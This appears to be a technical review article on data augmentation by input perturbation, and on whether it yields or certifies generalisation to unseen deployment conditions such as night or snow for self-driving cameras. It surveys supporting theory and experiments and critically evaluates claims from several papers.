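# Perturbation-based data augmentation for generalisation to unseen deployment conditions

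## What the method is and what is claimed for it

Data augmentation adds altered copies of existing examples to the data that a developer uses to train or test a machine-learning model. Each alteration is a perturbation, a controlled change to an input that should leave the correct answer as it was or change it in a way the developer can work out. The method is popular because data costs money and nobody can collect examples of every condition a system will meet. Luo, Mobahi and Bengio (2020), in *Data Augmentation via Structured Adversarial Perturbations*, describe its ultimate purpose modestly, as supplying extra natural-looking examples cheaply. Many developers also hope that a model which copes with small artificial changes will cope with real conditions that its data never included.

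### A camera that has only seen daylight

A developer might train a neural network to steer a car from front-camera images, using recordings of a human driver on dry roads in the daytime. Each training example pairs an image with the steering angle the driver chose. The training distribution is the mix of scenes these recordings are drawn from, including how often each kind occurs. The deployment distribution is the equivalent mix for the scenes the car meets in use. If the car goes on sale in northern Norway, much of the deployment distribution will be darkness, wet tarmac and snow, which are absent from the training distribution.

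The developer now copies each image several times and alters the copies in simple ways. *DeepTest* (Tian, Jana and colleagues, 2017), a tool for testing driving networks, brightened images by adding a constant between 10 and 100 to every pixel, tilted them by 3 to 30 degrees, and blurred them by averaging each pixel with its neighbours in a window of 3×3 to 6×6 pixels. Each copy keeps the steering angle attached to the original image.

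A perturbation has a direction (brightness, tilt or blur) and a magnitude (the size of the constant, the angle or the window). *Tangent Prop*, by Simard, Victorri and colleagues, writes $s(\alpha, x)$ for the image $x$ after a transformation of size $\alpha$, with $s(0, x) = x$. The choice of $s$ is the direction and $\alpha$ is the magnitude. As $\alpha$ grows, the altered image traces a curve through the space of all possible images. A network $G$ is invariant along that curve if $G(s(\alpha, x)) = G(x)$ for every $\alpha$ in some stated range. A weaker, local version requires only that the derivative of the output with respect to $\alpha$ is zero at $\alpha = 0$, so it constrains the output right next to $x$ but not along the rest of the curve.

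Deployment conditions are a near shift if they are close to something in the training or test data, and a far shift if they are far from all of it. These terms have little meaning without a specified measure of distance. For example, if the measure is average pixel brightness, a midnight photograph of a street and a noon photograph of the same street, darkened to match, are at distance zero. But the midnight photograph has headlight glare, sensor grain and an almost invisible pedestrian, while the darkened one still has shadows cast by the sun.

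A developer can limit the conditions in which a car is meant to work. The written list of those conditions is called the operational design domain. BSI's *Operational Design Domain (ODD) taxonomy for an automated driving system (ADS)* (2020) sorts them into scenery, environmental conditions such as weather, and moving elements such as traffic. The content of this British specification has since moved into the international standard ISO 34503. Standardland's glossary entry *ODD* gives an example that would suit the camera here, a vehicle that operates only in a set area, only in daylight, and at no more than 25 mph. That domain excludes night driving, so the engineering problem is to make sure the car detects dusk. A harder problem arises when the domain includes conditions that are missing from the data.

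### The training claim and the testing claim

People make two different claims about augmentation. The training claim is that exposing a model to small changes makes it work in very different conditions. The testing claim is that a model's success on small changes is evidence that it will work in very different conditions. Either claim could be true without the other. For example, augmentation might produce a car that drives well in snow without giving anyone a way to know that it will.

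Using the same perturbations for both training and testing also limits what the test can show. A developer who trains and tests a network on tilt, blur and brightness learns only whether it handles those three changes. *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations* (2019), which introduced two widely used sets of distorted photographs, ImageNet-C and ImageNet-P, accordingly presents them for benchmarking, not training.

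*Benchmarking Image Perturbations for Testing Automated Driving Assistance Systems* (Lambertenghi, Leonhard and Stocco, 2025) concludes that augmentation and retraining significantly improve performance "in novel, unseen environments", a claim that needs careful reading. Lambertenghi and colleagues trained a steering network to drive in clear weather in a simulator, then gave it one further pass of training on images perturbed at five intensities. They compared the two versions on a set of test roads under simulated weather and lighting. Retraining raised the share of roads completed from 14% to 57% in fog, from 42% to 78% in rain and from 21% to 78% under starlight.

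The paper's most striking figure is a rise in success rate from 5% to 85% in dark, overcast conditions, but the 5% is probably a misprint for 50%. The results table lists seven failures for that entry, and all its other success rates match their listed failures out of fourteen roads, although the text gives fifteen. Seven failures out of fourteen would be a 50% success rate.

The remaining gains are still large, but it is less clear that the environments were unseen. The retraining perturbations included synthetic fog, synthetic snow and changes of brightness, so the fog, snow and night tests were new renderings of changes already in the training data in cruder form. Rain is the most likely to have been new, since the perturbations included no rain filter. But the gain in rain may not be due to the perturbations alone, because the retraining data also came from newly generated roads, and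 success in clear weather rose too, from 64% to 78%. A third network, retrained on the same new roads without the perturbations, would have separated the effect of the roads from that of the perturbations. Lambertenghi and colleagues compare only the original and retrained networks, and they warn that gains in simulation may not carry over to real roads.

The testing claim has a different history. Tian and colleagues wanted to test steering networks without specifying the right answer again for every altered image. They used a metamorphic relation, a rule linking a program's outputs on related inputs. For a program that computes sines, one such rule is that $\sin(-x) = -\sin(x)$. For a car, the rule is that the steering angle should barely change when the lighting changes. *DeepRoad* (2018), a later tool of the same kind, applies the rule to weather and requires the predicted direction on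 the same road to be about the same on a fine day and a rainy one.

"About the same" needs a number, since a car can safely tolerate small variations in steering. Tian and colleagues took theirs from the network's ordinary errors. If $\hat\theta$ is the human driver's angle and $\theta_t$ the network's angle on the altered image, the network passes when

$$(\hat\theta - \theta_t)^2 \le \lambda \, \mathrm{MSE}_{\mathrm{orig}},$$

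where $\mathrm{MSE}_{\mathrm{orig}}$ is its mean squared error on the unaltered images and the tester picks $\lambda$. A small $\lambda$ raises false alarms and a large one misses faults. Three networks that had finished second, third and sixth in a public driving challenge produced thousands of violations. On the violating images the mean squared error was 0.41, against 0.035 on the originals.

This is a good way to find faults, because each violation gives the developer a particular image to inspect on which the network probably steers wrongly. The testing claim, though, is that a network with no violations will also behave well in conditions outside the suite, and that inference requires the perturbations to resemble those conditions. *On Testing Machine Learning Programs* (2018), a review, records the objection that blur, fog and rain filters cannot simulate complex weather. A crude rain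 filter can still expose a fault, but if it looks nothing like rain, passing the test is not evidence that the network will steer well in rain.

Developers need passing test results to persuade others that a system is safe enough. BSI treats the operational design domain as a source of test scenarios for the safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (UN News, 2026) reports that a UN forum adopted the first global regulations for fully autonomous driving systems in June 2026, with common safety requirements and a shared validation method.

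### Three ways of being far from the data

Both claims depend on the word "distant", which covers three situations that have rather little in common.

The car may meet a larger magnitude along a trained direction. For example, the street may be 60% darker than the original images when the training copies were at most 30% darker. The car may also meet a new combination of trained directions, such as an image that is both dark and blurred when the network was trained on dark images and blurred images separately. Or the change may lie along an unseen direction, one that no perturbation in the training or test data represents, such as snow covering the lane markings.

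A developer can test larger magnitudes by increasing the same parameter. They can also test combinations in principle, but ten directions, each either absent or present at one of five magnitudes, give about 60 million combinations. Luo and colleagues likewise object that random sampling in general becomes inefficient or hopeless once a transformation has many parameters. For an unseen direction, the developer has no parameter to adjust, because nobody has thought of the direction or nobody knows how to simulate it.

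Simard and colleagues point out that small transformations combine almost like vectors, so a network that is locally invariant to horizontal shifts and to vertical shifts is also locally invariant to the two together. Large changes do not combine this way. For example, lane markings may remain just visible under heavy darkness or heavy blur alone but disappear when the two are combined.

Experiments can distinguish the cases. *AutoJoin* (2022) scored steering models separately on clean images, on combined perturbations and on unseen ones. In one comparison, omitting hue, saturation and brightness perturbations from training raised accuracy on the combined set by 4.26 points but lowered it on the unseen set by 3.67. Testing only on combined perturbations would have made the omission look like an improvement.

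However, a perturbation that is absent from the training data can still resemble one that was included. *Are Adversarial Robustness and Common Perturbation Robustness Independent Attributes?* (2019) reports that a model trained with speckle noise got a robustness score of 0.96 on salt-and-pepper noise, which has a different pattern of specks. Different kinds of blur overlapped in the same way. Noise and blur were the only families where this happened among the study's 17 perturbations, which also included rotation, brightness and obstruction. A test on "unseen" noise may therefore be easier than it sounds.

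*Broadening the training set for alignment*, an essay about getting AI systems to carry good judgment into new situations, describes the training data as an island. It was written by a former researcher whose lab trained networks to recognise common objects, and it can be illustrated with forks. If a network is trained on forks with three tines and with five, a fork with four is a lake, a gap surrounded by training examples. If the training forks have three to five tines, a fork with two or six is a bay, because its material, shape and lighting are familiar but one important dimension is just outside the training range. A two-tined wooden fork, seen from below through a transparent table against the light, is well out to sea because it is unfamiliar in several dimensions at once.

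The six-tined fork is a case of larger magnitude. If every fork in training was metal, wood is an unseen direction, and the fork at sea adds an unfamiliar viewpoint and unfamiliar lighting. The essay gives no example of a pure combination, but one would be a five-tined fork under overhead light, when the training set had five-tined forks only in side light and overhead light only on three-tined forks. The lake is easy to miss. A developer who trains at brightness changes of 10 and 100 has left a gap at 50, even though 50 is within the range.

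The essay estimates that most evaluations of AI models are only slightly outside the training distribution. In its view, the hope that a model trained as a chatbot would behave well if it were running the world relies on generalisation much further outside that distribution.

### When a perturbation changes the right answer

Augmentation copies the original image's label onto the perturbed image, which avoids the work of labelling it but is valid only if the perturbation preserves the label. Changing the lighting in a picture of a fork does preserve it. Changing the number of tines might not, because people could reasonably disagree about whether a two-tined object is a fork, and someone would have to decide before the image could be labelled for training.

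The standard counterexample is a handwritten 6, which becomes a 9 when rotated 180 degrees. A developer who leaves the label at "6" has added a false example. *Text Data Augmentation Made Simple By Leveraging NLP Cloud APIs* (2018) excludes that rotation for this reason. In a small-scale test in *Self-supervised Label Augmentation via Input Transformations* (2019), a linear classifier could separate upright 6s from 9s, but its error rate was 13% when rotated copies were included under their original labels.

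Whether a rotation is harmless depends on the task and on the size of the rotation. *Meta Pseudo Labels* (2020) kept rotation among its augmentations for photographs of objects but removed it for photographs of house numbers. A 6 that leans ten degrees is still a 6, but Simard and colleagues observe that developers cannot use large distortions, because the correct answer stays the same only under small ones. Tian and colleagues acknowledge that it is hard to define the correct steering automatically when the camera is tilted 30 degrees. Lambertenghi and colleagues excluded rotation and capped every other perturbation at the highest intensity at which they could still make out the scene.

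This limits what augmentation can do about far shift. The developer often cannot just train at larger magnitudes along a direction like tilt, because past some point the copied labels are wrong. If the correct new label can be computed, the developer can change it along with the image. For example, the developer can shift a camera view sideways and adjust the steering angle to match.

### Where the method came from

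Early work concerned small changes to inputs. The simplest method is noise injection, which adds random noise to training inputs and in effect penalises jagged functions. By the early 1990s researchers were also training on distorted copies of handwritten characters. Simard and colleagues thought this wasteful because the copies were so similar to the originals. They proposed tangent propagation, which directly penalises a network when its output changes as the input moves in a chosen direction. In a small demonstration, it converged after 1,300 passes through the training data, compared with 8,000 for training on distorted copies.

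Chapelle, Weston and colleagues, in *Vicinal Risk Minimization*, then gave these techniques a common description. Ordinary training minimises the average loss at the training points themselves. Vicinal training replaces each point $x_i$ with a small cloud of probability $P_{x_i}$ and averages the loss over the cloud:

$$R_{\mathrm{vic}}(f) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \int \ell(f(x), y_i)\, dP_{x_i}(x).$$

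Using a round Gaussian cloud amounts to noise injection, as *Normalization Before Shaking Toward Learning Symmetrically Distributed Representation Without Margin* (2018) also notes. Stretching the cloud along a direction of invariance gives augmentation with the corresponding perturbation, and tangent propagation is the limit of very small deformations. *Mixup Regularization* (2025) still describes augmentation in these terms, but extends the principle considerably by offering it as a remedy for mismatch between the training data and new data as well as for scarce data. The clouds are centred on the training examples, and the label $y_i$ in the formula has been checked only at the centre of each cloud.

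## What mathematics guarantees far from the training data

The simplest perturbation adds random noise to each training example, with the same spread in every direction. *Training with Noise is Equivalent to Tikhonov Regularization* (Bishop, 1995) shows that when this noise is small, it acts as a penalty on how steeply the network's output changes near the training examples. Whether the penalty has any effect further away depends on the shape of the function the network computes.

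### Small noise penalises steep functions

Take a network with a single output $y(x)$, a target $t$ and squared error. At each training step the developer adds to the input a fresh random vector $\xi$, whose components are uncorrelated with mean zero and variance $\eta^2$. If the noise is small, a Taylor expansion approximates the output at the noisy point:

$$y(x+\xi) \approx y(x) + \xi\cdot\nabla y(x) + \tfrac12\,\xi^{\top}H(x)\,\xi,$$

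where $\nabla y$ is the gradient and $H$ the matrix of second derivatives. Now substitute this into the squared error and average over the noise. The terms linear in $\xi$ average to zero, the squared gradient term leaves $\eta^2\|\nabla y\|^2$, and the second-derivative term multiplies the error that was already there:

$$\tfrac12\,\mathbb{E}_{\xi}\,(y(x+\xi)-t)^2 \approx \tfrac12(y-t)^2 + \tfrac{\eta^2}{2}\left[\|\nabla y\|^2 + (y-t)\,\nabla^2 y\right].$$

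The last term is awkward because it can be negative. Bishop shows that it drops out. The function that minimises squared error gives the average target for each input, and the noise moves that optimum only by an amount of order $\eta^2$. So $y-t$, averaged over the targets, is itself of order $\eta^2$, and multiplying it by another $\eta^2$ makes it negligible. (Bishop's paper prints this term with an extra factor of one half, which makes no difference to the result.) What remains is ordinary training plus the penalty

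$$\tfrac{\eta^2}{2}\,\mathbb{E}_{x\sim\mathrm{train}}\,\|\nabla y(x)\|^2 .$$

Tangent propagation penalises the slope only in directions the developer chooses, whereas small noise penalises it in every direction. The derivation assumes that the noise is small enough for the Taylor expansion to hold and that the network is flexible enough to get close to the optimum. The penalty is also averaged only over the training distribution, so it does not penalise the slope at inputs that never occur in training.

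### In a linear model, local lessons hold everywhere

For linear regression the calculation is exact at any noise level, as *Dropout Training as Adaptive Regularization* (2013) notes. Suppose one feature $x$ has mean zero, variance 1 and covariance $c$ with a label $t$ that also has mean zero. If the developer adds independent noise of standard deviation $e$, the predictor $wx$ has expected squared error

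$$\mathbb{E}\,(t - w(x+\xi))^2 = \mathrm{Var}(t) - 2wc + w^2(1+e^2),$$

which is smallest at $w = c/(1+e^2)$. Without noise the weight is $c$. It falls only to $0.99c$ at $e=0.1$, and to $0.1c$ at $e=3$. So noise that is small beside the feature's own spread hardly changes the model. Noise equal to that spread halves the weight, and it takes noise three times as large as the spread to remove 90% of it.

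*Anchor regression* (Rothenhäusler, Meinshausen and colleagues, 2018) shows that shrinking the weights with a penalty on their squares gives the lowest worst-case error if deployment adds independent measurement error to the features, up to a fixed variance. A noisy sensor might meet this condition, but snow over lane markings does not.

Exact invariance is a much stronger property than shrinkage. Let the model be $f(x)=w\cdot x$ and let $v$ be a direction of change. If a single step of size $s \neq 0$ along $v$ leaves the output the same, then

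$$w\cdot(x+sv) - w\cdot x = s\,(w\cdot v) = 0,$$

so $w\cdot v = 0$, and the output stays the same for a step of any size from any starting point. A linear model that exactly ignores a slight darkening, made by subtracting a constant from every pixel, also ignores a drastic one. Approximate invariance does not extend in this way. If $w\cdot v = 0.01$, a step of 1 changes the output by 0.01 and a step of 1,000 changes it by 10.

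### A nonlinear model can be flat nearby and steep elsewhere

Suppose now that $u$ is an input's coordinate along $v$, that every training example has $u=0$, and that the correct output is zero whatever the value of $u$. Consider the function

$$f(u) = \max(0,\,|u|-e).$$

Let $u$ be the displacement from the data along $v$, and let $\mathrm{ReLU}(z)=\max(0,z)$. The function $\mathrm{ReLU}(u-e)+\mathrm{ReLU}(-u-e)$ is zero, with zero gradient, within distance $e$ of the data, so it passes every test made of perturbations along $v$ up to magnitude $e$. Beyond that distance it grows without limit. The function that is zero everywhere fits the same perturbed data equally well, so nothing in the data favours it over the one that grows. Neural networks commonly use ReLU units, and two of them are enough to produce the growing function exactly.

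Searching for harder perturbations of the same size does not help. Robey, Chamon and colleagues (2021), in *Adversarial Robustness with Semi-Infinite Constrained Learning*, prove that training against the worst perturbation in a fixed set is equivalent to training against the worst probability distribution over that set. Random augmentation corresponds to one suboptimal distribution. But all these distributions put their weight inside the set, here $|u|\le e$, where the counterexample makes no errors for training to correct.

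Even if a function fits the data, training may not find it. A finite ReLU network has finitely many linear pieces, so its output eventually becomes linear along any ray. *How Neural Networks Extrapolate* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) proves a rate for very wide two-layer networks trained by gradient descent in a regime where the weights change little. At distance $t$ from the origin, the slope along the ray differs from its final value by an amount of order $1/t$. A network of this kind that has learned a quadratic relationship on its training range therefore makes large errors outside it.

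The same paper has a positive result for the case where the true relationship is linear. If the training data surround the origin in every direction, the network's predictions converge to the truth as the amount of data grows, even far outside the training range. The condition on directions is hard for augmentation to meet. The network is safe at every distance along $v$ only if its final slope along $v$ is exactly zero, which flatness over a short interval does not ensure.

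### Guarantees that reach further

Some theorems do cover large changes, and they do it by assuming something about the world that the training examples alone cannot establish.

Chen, Dobriban and Lee (2019), in *A Group-Theoretic Framework for Data Augmentation*, assume that the perturbations form a group. This means that performing any two in succession gives another perturbation in the set, and that each can be undone. They also assume, in the exact version of the theory, that transforming all the data leaves its distribution the same. If the transformations are rotations, an image of a bird must be exactly as likely as any rotated copy of it. For any function $f$, they then define an average over all the transformed versions of an input:

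$$\bar f(x) = \mathbb{E}_g\, f(gx).$$

This average gives the same output for $x$ and $gx$ however large the rotation $g$ is. Chen and colleagues prove that averaging leaves the mean of $f$ unchanged and reduces its variance by exactly the amount that came from variation among transformed copies:

$$\mathrm{Var}\, f(X) = \mathrm{Var}\, \bar f(X) + \mathbb{E}_X\, \mathrm{Var}_g\, f(gX).$$

Averaging an estimator in this way never increases its mean squared error. Training on randomly transformed copies is a related method that takes less computation. It minimises the averaged loss, which encourages the trained network to be invariant but does not guarantee that it will be.

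The group assumption is strong. If the group contains a 10-degree rotation, it must also contain that rotation repeated eighteen times, which turns a 6 into a 9. Many common perturbations cannot form a group because they lose information that cannot be restored, as when a blur removes detail or darkening clips pixels to black. Chen and colleagues treat noise separately because adding it cannot leave the distribution exactly the same. They also assume that the transformed images were already as common as the originals, so their theorem is about learning more from limited data and doesn't cover unseen conditions, such as snow for a car trained without it.

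When the invariance is only approximate, averaging introduces bias. An extreme example is estimating the mean of a normal distribution from one observation $X$, using a group that flips its sign. The average of $X$ and $-X$ is always zero, which is correct if the distribution is symmetric about zero but wrong if the true mean is 2. Chen and colleagues conclude that augmentation may not always help when exact invariance fails, and that the result depends partly on how far the transformed data lie from the original.

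Anchor regression learns its directions of change from the data. It needs an extra variable $A$, the anchor, that records a source of variation, such as the place or batch an observation came from. Write $P_A$ for the part of a quantity that $A$ predicts linearly. Rothenhäusler and colleagues choose the weights $b$ to minimise

$$\mathbb{E}\big[((\mathrm{Id}-P_A)(Y-X^{\top}b))^2\big] + \gamma\,\mathbb{E}\big[(P_A(Y-X^{\top}b))^2\big].$$

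At $\gamma=1$ this is ordinary least squares, and a larger $\gamma$ puts more weight on errors that vary with the anchor. Their main theorem assumes a linear causal model in which the anchor shifts the other variables through a matrix $M$. For every $b$, the objective then equals the worst-case error over a set of shifts $v$ in deployment:

$$\sup_{v\in C^{\gamma}} \mathbb{E}_v\big[(Y-X^{\top}b)^2\big], \qquad C^{\gamma} = \{v : vv^{\top} \preceq \gamma\, M\,\mathbb{E}[AA^{\top}]\,M^{\top}\}.$$

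The symbol $\preceq$ means that the right-hand matrix minus the left-hand one has no negative eigenvalues. In one dimension, the set contains every shift up to $\sqrt{\gamma}$ times the typical size of the anchor's effect in the training data.

In their worked example, $A$ is $+1$ or $-1$ at random, and a hidden variable $H$ influences both the predictor, $X = A + H + \varepsilon_X$, and the outcome, $Y = X + 2H + \varepsilon_Y$. $H$ and both noise terms have variance 1. The true causal weight on $X$ is 1, but ordinary least squares gives about 1.67 because $X$ is correlated with $H$. If deployment replaces $A$ with a fixed shift $t$, the expected squared error of the prediction $bX$ is $(1-b)^2t^2 + (3-b)^2 + (1-b)^2 + 1$.

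| Method | Weight on $X$ | Error at shift 1 (as in training) | Error at shift 1.8 | Error at shift 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary least squares | 1.67 | 3.67 | 4.66 | 47.7 |
| Anchor regression, $\gamma=5$ | 1.29 | 4.10 | 4.28 | 12.2 |
| Causal weight | 1.00 | 5.00 | 5.00 | 5.00 |

With $\gamma=5$, anchor regression has the lowest worst-case error for shifts up to $\sqrt5$, or about 2.24. Past a shift of about 3.5, the causal weight does better. The causal weight is safe for shifts of any size, but its error under training conditions is about a third higher.

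These guarantees protect against larger shifts in known directions, because $C^\gamma$ contains only shifts in directions in which the anchor moved the training data, however large $\gamma$ becomes. Knowing the causal weight does not solve this problem either. In a second example, Rothenhäusler and colleagues shift the hidden variable instead of $X$, and the causal weight does worse than least squares and anchor regression at every size of shift.

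Akbar, Kilbertus and colleagues (2025), in *An Analysis of Causal Effect Estimation using Outcome Invariant Data Augmentation*, connect this line of work to augmentation. If a perturbation leaves the outcome unchanged, the altered copies have the same distribution as data from an experiment that intervened on the input. They prove that, in a linear Gaussian model with unlimited data, regression on augmented data is never further from the true causal function than plain regression, and is closer only if the perturbation alters features whose correlation with the outcome is spurious. As in the $c/(1+e^2)$ calculation, noise on a misleading feature reduces the weight the model gives it. To benefit, a developer therefore has to know or guess which features are misleading.

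Akbar and colleagues tested this on data from a physical device. A 3×3-pixel image on a screen determines the voltage from a light sensor, while two LEDs with a common hidden control disturb the camera and the sensor. Adding Gaussian noise to the inputs brought the fitted function closer to the true one, and treating the noise values as something like an anchor brought it closer still. The second method also has a worst-case guarantee, which again covers shifts larger than those used in the augmentation, but only in the same directions.

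Engression (Shen and Meinshausen, 2023) is a method that uses natural noise in the data to learn about unseen inputs. Suppose the outcome is $Y = g(X+\eta)$, where $g$ is strictly increasing and the noise $\eta$ is added to $X$ before $g$ is applied. If the largest $X$ in the data is 10 and $\eta$ lies between $-1$ and $1$, the outcomes recorded at $X=10$ include values of $g$ up to $g(11)$. A method that fits the whole distribution of $Y$ at each $X$, not just its average, can use these values to predict beyond 10. Engression fits this distribution by training a network to generate random outcomes that match it.

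How far the method can extrapolate depends on the size of the noise. The argument fails if the noise enters after $g$, as in $Y=g(X)+\eta$, because the scatter at $X=10$ then contains no information about $g(11)$. It also fails for noise that a developer adds, because an augmented copy keeps the old label, whereas in engression the outcome responds to the noise. The copy therefore provides no information about how the correct answer changes beyond the training data.

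### The argument from flat minima

Yoo and Yoon (2025), in *A Flat Minima Perspective on Understanding Augmentations and Model Robustness*, aim for a much more general explanation of why augmentation should help against corrupted images, adversarial attacks and changes of visual style. Their argument is based on flat minima, which are settings of a network's weights where the loss stays low when the weights change slightly.

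They begin by matching changes in the input to changes in the weights. Write the network as $f(x;\theta)$, with weights $\theta$, and let $J_x$ and $J_\theta$ be the matrices of its derivatives with respect to inputs and weights. To first order, an input change $\delta$ has the same effect on the output as a weight change $\Delta$ when

$$J_x\,\delta = J_\theta\,\Delta .$$

An input ball of radius $(\sigma^{\theta}_{\max}/\sigma^{x}_{\min})\gamma$ is therefore large enough to reproduce every weight change up to size $\gamma$. Here $\sigma^{\theta}_{\max}$ is the largest singular value of $J_\theta$, $\sigma^{x}_{\min}$ is the smallest singular value of $J_x$, and the ratio is its maximum over the training data. On CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes, Yoo and Yoon report $\sigma^{\theta}_{\max} = 52.56$ and $\sigma^{x}_{\min} = 0.20$. The ratio is about 263, although they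 consider these values moderate enough to avoid a loose bound. With this ratio, low loss within distance 1 of every image would guarantee low loss only within about 0.004 of the weights.

The next step assumes that augmentation produces images with positive probability density everywhere in some ball of radius $\gamma_{\mathcal A}$ around each original. A network with zero loss on all of these images has zero loss across the ball, and by the matching argument its minimum is flat over a corresponding region of weights. This assumption is hard to satisfy. A 32×32 colour image has 3,072 values, while brightness, tilt and blur have one parameter each. Combining them produces a surface of at most three dimensions, so almost all of the ball contains no augmented images.

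The final step is a bound on the error $\mathcal E_{\mathcal T}$ under a target distribution $\mathcal T$, which can be the deployment distribution. With probability at least $1-\delta$ (here a small number and no longer an input change),

$$\mathcal E_{\mathcal T}(\tilde\theta^*) < \hat{\mathcal E}_{\tilde{\mathcal D}}(\tilde\theta^*) + \tfrac12\mathrm{Div}(\mathcal D,\mathcal T) + \max_k\sqrt{\frac{v_k\log(N/v_k)+\log(M/\delta)}{N}} .$$

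The first term on the right is the training error on augmented data. The last term reflects the limited sample, where $N$ is the number of augmented examples and $v_k$ measures the complexity of the $k$-th of $M$ regions covering the weights. A larger augmentation radius tightens the bound by reducing $M$. The middle term, half the divergence between $\mathcal D$ and $\mathcal T$, measures the shift as the largest difference between the probabilities that the two distributions give to any one set $A$ of inputs.

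$\mathcal D$ is the original training distribution, before augmentation, so augmentation can't change the divergence term. If training and deployment have no inputs in common, let $A$ be the set of all possible training inputs. It has probability 1 under $\mathcal D$ and 0 under $\mathcal T$, so half the divergence is 1. An error rate can't exceed 1, so the bound would hold even for a network that was always wrong. Daylight streets and snow-covered streets are disjoint in this way, and so, for practical purposes, are clean photographs and heavily corrupted copies of them.

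One could just as easily prove a bound with the augmented distribution $\tilde{\mathcal D}$ in the middle term and a sampling term for augmented data. The middle term would then shrink when the augmented images overlapped with those in deployment, whereas Yoo and Yoon's bound shrinks when augmentation fills the neighbourhood of the original images.

Their experiments allow a comparison of the two ideas. They measured density as the share of augmented images within a given distance of the original (Minimal Sample Distance instead compares augmented images with the test corruptions). The share does not depend on the direction of the change, so an augmentation that made only tiny changes in brightness would score well. Of the five methods they tested, AugMix and PixMix blend altered or additional images into the original, RandAugment applies randomly chosen standard alterations, and DeepAugment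 and StyleAug use another network to change an image's appearance. The table shows each method's density and the change in error or accuracy, in percentage points, relative to training without these augmentations. Improvements are negative in the two corruption columns, which give error, and positive in the last two, which give accuracy.

| Method | Nearby share, CIFAR-100 | Error, CIFAR-100-C | Nearby share, ImageNet | Error, ImageNet-C | Accuracy, PACS | Accuracy, OfficeHome |
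|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AugMix | 2.02% | −16.4 | 1.13% | −0.03 | +2.3 | +0.3 |
| RandAugment | 0.61% | −12.5 | 0.34% | −2.5 | +3.6 | −0.8 |
| PixMix | 0.12% | −23.9 | 0.54% | −7.9 | −0.3 | −4.5 |
| DeepAugment | 0.00% | +3.3 | 1.10% | −12.7 | −15.4 | −23.5 |
| StyleAug | 0.00% | +11.9 | 0.01% | +6.2 | +3.9 | −3.7 |

("Nearby" means within distance 0.1 for CIFAR-100 and 40 for ImageNet.)

Yoo and Yoon read their results as strong support for the theory. The results on corrupted images partly support that reading. On CIFAR-100, all three methods with nearby samples reduced error, and the two without them did not. DeepAugment had no nearby samples on CIFAR-100 and was harmful there, but it did produce them on ImageNet, where it was the best method. Their further claim, that denser coverage brings larger gains, does not fit the results. PixMix gained most on CIFAR-100 with about a seventeenth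 of AugMix's density. On ImageNet, AugMix and DeepAugment had almost equal densities, yet AugMix reduced error by 0.03 points and DeepAugment by 12.7.

Another experiment is hard to reconcile with the theory. DeepAugment and StyleAug both leave the neighbourhood empty on the CIFAR sets, so Yoo and Yoon expected little benefit from combining them. But the combination had an error of 24.8% on corrupted CIFAR-10 images, compared with 30.5% for the baseline and at least 30.5% for either method alone.

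The tests on new visual styles come closest to conditions far from the training data, and their results fit the mathematics least well. PACS contains photographs, art paintings, cartoons and sketches of the same kinds of object, and networks are trained on some styles and tested on another. StyleAug had the highest accuracy on PACS, 83.7% against a baseline of 79.8%, although the paper states that it "yields no robustness gains". On OfficeHome, which also tests across styles, four of the five methods lowered accuracy and the fifth, AugMix, raised it by only 0.3 points.

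A simpler explanation for the PACS result is that StyleAug varies style, which is also what changes in the test. If so, StyleAug helps because it changes images in the same direction as the test does, and nearness to the original contributes little. This explanation is tentative because StyleAug did not help on OfficeHome and Yoo and Yoon gave it extra tuning in these tests. They also measured density only on the CIFAR and ImageNet data, where StyleAug's values were near zero, so its density on PACS is inferred from those values.

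### What no training method can guarantee

Any guarantee of accuracy in deployment requires some assumption about deployment. Consider two possible worlds in which every input in the training region has the same label, but every input in a separate deployment region has opposite labels. The training data are the same in both worlds, so a learner produces the same classifier. Whatever that classifier predicts in deployment, its error rates in the two worlds add up to 1, so it is wrong at least half the time in at least one of them. Augmented copies don't change this, because the developer computes them from the same examples. Only knowledge that rules out one of the worlds can help, such as knowing that a certain change to the input never affects the label.

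*Impossibility Theorems for Domain Adaptation* (Ben-David, Lu and colleagues, 2010) proves that learners can still fail under much more favourable conditions. Suppose the learner also sees any number of unlabelled deployment inputs, the same rule labels the inputs in training and deployment, and some single classifier available to the learner is almost perfect in both. For any learner, there are still cases in which its deployment error is at least one half with probability at least one half. These conditions do not require the training and deployment inputs to be close to each other. A companion theorem shows that closeness is not enough either if no single classifier does well in both training and deployment.

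Akbar and colleagues conclude that, since nobody can generalise to arbitrary test conditions, the choice of perturbations expresses a belief about which conditions will occur.

Raghunathan, Xie and colleagues (2020), in *Understanding and Mitigating the Tradeoff Between Robustness and Accuracy*, prove that augmentation can raise a model's ordinary error even when every added label is correct. They study linear regression with fewer examples than weights, where many sets of weights fit the data perfectly and the learner chooses the one with the smallest norm.

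A small example shows how adding a correctly labelled copy can increase a model's error. Let the true weights be $(1, 0, -1)$ and the only training example be $(1,0,0)$, with label 1. The smallest weights that fit are $(1,0,0)$. Adding $(1,1,1)$ to the input does not change the correct label, because $1+0-1=0$, so the developer adds the copy $(2,1,1)$, also with label 1. The smallest weights that fit both examples are $(1,-\tfrac12,-\tfrac12)$. Suppose the three features are independent in ordinary use, with mean zero and variances 1, 9 and 1. The first model is wrong only in the third weight, and its expected squared error is 1. In the second model, the third weight is wrong by half as much, but the second weight is now also wrong by $\tfrac12$. Because the second feature varies much more, the expected squared error rises to $\tfrac94+\tfrac14=2.5$.

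Correct augmentation never moves the smallest-norm solution further from the true weights in Euclidean distance. Here the squared distance fell from 1 to $\tfrac12$. But the error depends on how much each feature varies in the data the model is tested on. If deployment gave the second feature a variance of 1 and the third a variance of 100, the original model's error would be 100 and the augmented one's about 25. So the same correct augmentation can increase error on the original distribution and reduce it on a shifted one. Akbar and colleagues' guarantee does not conflict with this, since it assumes unlimited data. Raghunathan and colleagues show that, in the linear setting, adding unlabelled examples with labels from the original model removes the increase in error on the original distribution.

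*The Geometry of Invariant Learning* (Bouyahia, LeBlanc and Marchand, 2026) describes a similar compromise. It bounds the gap between training loss and loss on new data with three terms: the divergence between the original and augmented distributions, the trained model's dependence on its particular training examples, and its sensitivity to the choice of augmentations. The group diameter, which is the furthest that any augmentation moves an input, controls all three. Small diameters keep the data realistic but do little to prevent overfitting, while large ones make training more stable but add bias, so moderate values work best. The experiments use small rotations and shifts of handwritten digits and pictures of clothing. The bound covers only new data from the original distribution.

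## Experiments with artificial image distortions

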